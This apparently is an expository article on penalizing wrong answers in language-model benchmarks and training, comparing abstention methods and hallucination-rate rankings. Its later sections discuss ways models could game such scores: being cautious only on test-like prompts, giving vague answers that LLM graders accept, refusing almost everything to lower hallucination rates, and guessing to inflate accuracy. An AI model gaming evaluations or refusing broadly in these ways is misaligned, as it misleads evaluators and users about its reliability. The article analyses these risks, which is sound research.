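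Che and colleagues are slightly stricter and want correctness to have more weight than the Brier term. When the two have equal weight, an honest model's reward is p², which hardly changes when p is near 0. A model that gets almost everything wrong therefore has little incentive to improve.

Testing theorists studied this kind of scoring long before language models existed. Tan and colleagues trace it to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

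### Trained decisions against outside thresholds

Neither approach is clearly better. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR combined with an outside threshold, using the same scores as in the benchmark table but pooling all the questions. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 vs. 0.214), and RLEC scored higher with the 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 vs. 0.236). They trained each model once, so the reversal may not be reliable. The RLCR model they examined reported confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so an outside program couldn't use it to distinguish a threshold of 81% from one of 89%.

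Mohamadi and colleagues found more clearly that training abstention directly helps. On MATH, their models matched an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty and scored higher at every other penalty, with the largest gap at the highest one. They argue that estimating confidence after an answer is finished is too late on reasoning problems, because a model must also decide whether to keep searching for a solution or give up.

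But they compared one RLCR-style model with five models, each trained for a single penalty. Their result suggests that a developer who knows the penalty in advance should train for it. It doesn't show that direct training is better for a model that must follow any penalty, and the model they trained to do that responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

Terven and colleagues had more success on factual questions with a separate judge, a copy of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to predict whether the original model's answers were correct. They released only answers whose predicted chance of being correct exceeded the threshold. On 200 TriviaQA questions, raising the threshold from 60% to 95% lowered coverage from 46% to 1%. Coverage for the model trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 30% to 25% on the same questions and thresholds.

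The judge also assessed the original model's answers better than the model itself did. On average across the 65% and 85% thresholds, it released answers to 31% of TriviaQA questions, up from 20%, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, down from 23.0%. But on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, it scored slightly below the always-abstain baseline.

Moon's results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the choice between training a model to state its confidence and training it directly to decide whether to answer. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its confidence, two of three runs produced a model that gave 29% for nearly every answer, which is useless for selecting among them. The same training worked with Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 75%, using its stated confidence to decide whether to answer gave an average score of +0.074, close to the +0.088 from training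 the decision directly.

### A permanent difference or a result of training

The evidence suggests that a difference in training explains why RLEC taught models to respond to the threshold and explicit risk thresholding didn't. Both methods used models of the same size and the same rule for when to answer, and the response disappeared when He and colleagues put normalization back into RLEC. An inability to follow different penalties with one set of parameters can't explain these results. The gradual shrinking of rewards seems less important, since versions with no shrinkage or with constant partial shrinkage scored slightly higher on average (0.222 versus 0.214), though they did worse on AIME.

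A trained model may still be less flexible than a student. The Madrid pupils changed their behavior after reading a short instruction, whereas RLEC needed 1.2 million graded responses. He et al. also tested their model only with the sentence it had seen in training. A student who understands the rule will treat "answer only if you are 75% sure" and "a wrong answer loses 3 points" as the same instruction. Moon's model treated them differently, and nobody has reported whether an RLEC model would do better.

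An outside threshold avoids the problem of wording, because a program compares the model's confidence with the threshold. The program still needs accurate confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions, and neither the judge trained by Terven and colleagues nor Moon's converted probabilities could reliably provide them. The Madrid pupils also judged their own answers inaccurately, overestimating how many questions they had got right.

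## Penalized scores as rankings and as optimization targets

The training experiments used penalized scores as rewards. Kalai and colleagues instead proposed adding penalties to benchmarks, which affect models only indirectly, through developers' choices.

### Measuring, selecting and rewarding

Developers can use the same score in three ways. They can use it to evaluate a finished model, for example to tell customers how often the model is wrong. They can test several versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. Or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

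Measuring a model does not change it. Choosing among ten versions can favour one that scores well for a bad reason, but only if at least one of them already has a flaw that raises its score. Training tries a much wider range of behaviours. RLEC, the method that taught a model to follow stated thresholds, used 1.2 million graded responses, and any habit that earned extra reward could become more common during training.

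A measure often becomes less accurate once people try to maximize it, which is called a Goodhart effect after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam marks, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, and marks may then rise faster than knowledge. The risk is smallest when a developer uses a score only to measure a model and largest when the score is the reward in training.

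In practice, benchmark scores rarely serve only as measurements. Google reported results on GPQA, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results on the same tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench gives a faulty repair to a program the same score as an admission of uncertainty. A developer who wants a better published result therefore has a reason to prefer versions of a model that always attempt a repair.

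A developer can build its next model from the version that scored best. Universities also select applicants by exam score, and coaching adapts applicants to the exam, but one year's top scorers are not the starting point for the next year's applicants.

### Luck and the length of the test

Exam penalties are partly meant to reduce the effect of luck on marks. Suppose two students each know 15 answers on a test of 25 five-option questions and guess blindly on the other 10. The guesses add 2 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so their marks can easily differ by 2 points even though they know the same amount. If a penalty leads both to leave those questions blank, the difference disappears.

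A short test also involves luck because it includes only a few of the questions an examiner could have asked. If someone would get 30% of all such questions right, their measured accuracy on a 25-question test has a standard error (its typical distance from 30%) of √(0.3 × 0.7/25), or about 9 percentage points. On the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the standard error is only 0.7 points. SimpleQA also requires free-text answers, so a blind guess is rarely right.

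Scores on a large benchmark therefore contain little luck for a penalty to remove. A penalty can even add noise when a model answers every question, because it widens the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers. At λ = 9, such a model's standard error on SimpleQA would be 0.07 points per question, ten times as large as without a penalty. A benchmark penalty is mainly meant to express how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Espinosa and Gardeazabal could look for the best exam penalty by minimizing measurement error, but that method can't determine how much harm a chatbot's false answer does.

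Test length also affects selection. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and their chance errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors above their true level on average. That is 14 percentage points on a 25-question test and 1 point on SimpleQA. The actual exaggeration would be somewhat smaller because the versions all answer the same questions. A longer test reduces this error, but it doesn't correct a scoring rule that favours guessing. Under such a rule, adding questions makes it more certain that the version that guesses most will win.

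### How a penalty changes the ranking

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In each cell of the table, the first number is a model's ordinary score and the second is its score with a consistency check, described below.

| Model | No stated rule, λ = 0 | No stated rule, λ = 1 | Stated rule, λ = 0 | Stated rule, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
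| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the models aren't told a scoring rule, GPT-5 has higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 against 0.37) but a lower penalized score at λ = 1 (0.05 against 0.07). Both scores come from the same answers, so subtracting the penalized score from accuracy gives each model's share of wrong answers. GPT-5 got 44% of the questions wrong and declined 7%, while Opus 4.5 got 30% wrong and declined 33%. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.86.

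When the prompt states the rule for λ = 1, GPT-5 leads Opus 4.5 again, 0.18 to 0.14. GPT-5 had been answering many questions it was likely to get wrong, so it had more to gain from becoming cautious. Opus 4.5's earlier lead of 0.02 could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is up to about 0.02, but GPT-5's lead of 0.12 in accuracy was too large for chance to explain.

But about two thirds of that accuracy lead came from GPT-5 guessing more often. When the prompt told both models always to give their best guess, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose to 0.46 and GPT-5's to 0.50, which shrank the gap from 12 points to 4. Kalai and colleagues caution that the experiment isn't a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used each model's default settings and did not equalize costs.

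They mainly wanted to know whether a benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The check returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

Without a stated rule, the check lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it sometimes discarded a right answer. A developer who selects by accuracy would reject the check. At λ = 1, the check raised every model's score. For GPT-5, it cut errors from 44% to 14% of all questions and improved the score more than stating the rule did (0.28 compared with 0.18).

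With a stated rule, the check raised scores at every penalty, including λ = 0. At λ = 0, however, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. They could switch procedures only because the prompt stated the penalty. The result therefore means that a developer can add an error-reducing method without losing accuracy if the method can be switched off. It doesn't mean that abstaining helps when errors carry no penalty. The check also takes three model calls per question, and the scores don't account for the extra computation.

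OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show that even a tiny penalty can reverse a ranking. Given their shares of right and wrong answers, the two models tie when

0.24 − 0.75λ = 0.22 − 0.26λ,

which gives λ ≈ 0.04, or a threshold of about 4%. At the old SAT penalty of a quarter of a point, the newer model would lead by 0.155 to 0.053.

When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test for their *Nature* paper, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. At these rates, the two models tie at λ ≈ 0.08. When a prompt told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the older model had looked more knowledgeable mainly because it guessed more. At λ = 1, GPT-5-mini would score higher than o4-mini, but both were overconfident for that penalty and would score below the always-abstain baseline.

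### Penalized scores in use

Some penalized scores are already in regular use. Anthropic's "net score", which sets λ = 1, appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. Kalai and colleagues consider this score arguably better than accuracy alone. The system card shows that Anthropic measures the score, but not whether it also uses the score to choose or train models.

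The best-known public ranking of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and two colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It uses factual questions to test both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

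The main score runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to λ = 1. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model didn't get right. A rate of 100% means that the model answers wrongly whenever it fails to answer correctly. If A is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then the score divided by 100 is

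A − h(1 − A).

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. For Carbon, the formula gives an accuracy of about 59%, based on its score and its hallucination rate of 11%. The next table compares Carbon and Fable 5.1 and rescores their answers at higher penalties. Its figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

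| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Accuracy when answering | 93% | 76% |
| Average score at λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Average score at λ = 3 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Average score at λ = 9 | 0.18 | −1.30 |

Carbon would beat the always-abstain baseline even at λ = 9. None of the four models in the *Nature* experiment beat it on SimpleQA at λ = 3 or λ = 9, even when the prompt stated the penalty. The two tests use different questions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, Carbon's result shows that a leading model can now be cautious enough to beat the baseline under a steep penalty while answering most questions.

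### How abstention changed from one release to the next

Not all leading companies have moved towards more abstention. The table lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience from older to newer models. An asterisk marks a rate calculated from published accuracy figures and scores.

| Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 88%, Gemini 3 Pro 88%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%*, Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% |
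| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 81%, GPT-5.5 86%*, GPT-5.6 Sol 92%, GPT-6 Astra 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%*, Claude Fable 5 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 73% |

The Gemini 4 figures come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The decline at Google began before this change and is too large for it to explain.

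Google's models show most clearly what a penalized score adds to accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%, because it was more accurate than its rivals, not more cautious. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was slightly less accurate (55% compared with 56%), yet its score rose from 16 to 33, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Argon reduced the hallucination rate further, to only 4%, but its score of at most 46 implies accuracy below 50%. Carbon answers more questions, and its additional right answers outweigh its additional errors.

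OpenAI's large change came with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but ranked only third with its score of 20. GPT-5.6 Sol answered even more readily. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. More abstention alone could not have raised accuracy, so Astra must also have answered some questions correctly that Sol got wrong or declined.

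Anthropic's models moved the other way. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first ranking because of its low hallucination rate, although even the best models then scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5 instead set a record in June 2026 through high accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5's hallucination rate had risen to 50% because the model answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis's figures for Opus 5 at its highest setting, 61% accuracy and a score of 37, imply a hallucination rate of about 62%.

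Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its additional errors cancelled out the gain.

The sharp drops at Google and OpenAI came after AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, as Kalai and colleagues would predict if penalized rankings influence developers. But Anthropic's models were ranked on the same benchmark and became less cautious. Customer complaints, new training methods or the companies' own tests could also explain the drops, so the timing is weak evidence that the benchmark caused them.

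### Raising the score without becoming more reliable

Companies now advertise low hallucination rates, so they have a reason to optimize the measure. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. It also changed the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance, and the revision isn't evidence that the company tuned the model to the test. The revision does show how much a "hallucination rate" depends on how it is measured, as does the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model under its own definition.

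One possible Goodhart effect is tuning a model to a single penalty. Researchers have documented this in training, where models did best at or near the penalty they were trained with. Developers may also have tuned released models to λ = 1 because public rankings use it. This is conjecture, but the ranking would allow it. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score about 43.4 on the original version of AA-Omniscience, because the newer model's rates of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points. At λ = 3, the same answers would give Fable 5 an average score of −0.01 and Fable 5.1 a score of −0.04. A developer who looks only at the published score has no reason to prefer either model, but a hospital or law firm might.

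Testing at several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, would expose a model that has learned only one level of caution. But it also creates a risk that a model will learn to abstain only when the prompt looks like a test, as a prompt with a notice about points and thresholds obviously does. No study described so far has documented a released model that is cautious on benchmarks and careless with users, though Moon's training experiment provides evidence that such a gap could arise. The caution that OLMo 3 had learned in that experiment almost vanished when the prompt asked for a short reply.

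Students also behave differently in exams than elsewhere, but they learn outside school, too, when to admit ignorance. If developers optimize a model only on prompts that state a penalty, those scores don't determine how it behaves on prompts that don't state one.

A model can also avoid a penalty by answering vaguely. If it doesn't know a date, it can name a decade or write several paragraphs that mention a few possibilities. Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long responses that are wrong, even in mathematics. AA-Omniscience grades partial answers separately, so a vague response doesn't count as correct. But its hallucination rate doesn't count partial answers as errors, so being vague can lower the rate.

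The idea that penalties have made models vaguer is only conjecture. Fable 5.1, at least, seems to give few partial answers. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers together make up about 91%. If the remaining attempts were partial answers, they would account for only about 2% of all questions.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. Artificial Analysis at one point found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that very likely declined almost every question it didn't know the answer to. Refusing helps less on the main score, where a model that declines every question gets 0 and ranks below any model with more right answers than wrong ones. But using that score as a training reward can still push a model to refuse everything.

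Refusing helps a model more in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, because the index doesn't use the penalized score. The Artificial Analysis methodology gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would receive the full 5 points for never hallucinating. A model that answered every question would need more than 50% accuracy to score higher than that.

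Combining the two measures can also lower a model's index score when it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose that a model gets 2,040 of the 3,000 questions right and 660 wrong, and declines 300. If it then answered 30 of the declined questions correctly, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.11 for hallucination, because the same 660 errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. On the penalized score, it would gain a full point out of 100. The drop in the index score follows from the formula, but any claim that a developer has exploited it would be conjecture.

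Claude Fable 5 declines certain requests for safety reasons rather than uncertainty, and Anthropic's system can pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Penalized scoring would give a safety refusal the same 0 as "I don't know", although a model that refuses a biology question for safety reasons may well know the answer. If a benchmark doesn't separate the two kinds of refusal, people could mistake strict safety rules for good judgment about what the model knows.

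Developers may also train on a public benchmark's questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. It reported that when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the average difference between public and private scores across 86 models was only 0.2 points, and the scores were almost perfectly correlated. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had trained on them. This comparison can't detect vague answers or tuning to λ = 1, because both would raise public and private scores equally.

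### Accuracy scores and everyday questions

These risks are a reason to design penalized benchmarks carefully, but they don't show that accuracy is safer. Accuracy is also an optimization target, and Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's companion article that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main rankings reward lucky guesses. The results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini support the claim that accuracy rankings reward guessing, since the model with higher accuracy made almost three times as many errors, but they don't show how much such rankings influenced training at OpenAI.

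Scores with and without a penalty are therefore both imperfect targets. A penalty removes the gain from guesses that are unlikely to be right, and the remaining ways to raise the score dishonestly require a flaw in the grading or a gap between tests and ordinary use. Reporting several measures together also makes some of these tricks easier to notice. For example, a very low hallucination rate combined with low accuracy suggests that a model is refusing too much.

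A harder objection, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could adjust correctly to every stated penalty and still misjudge how much caution an ordinary medical question needs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden, question-specific penalties could measure this judgment, but someone would have to decide how harmful each possible error is.

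The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't settle how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be, because any positive penalty is consistent with it, from a hundredth of a point to a hundred points.
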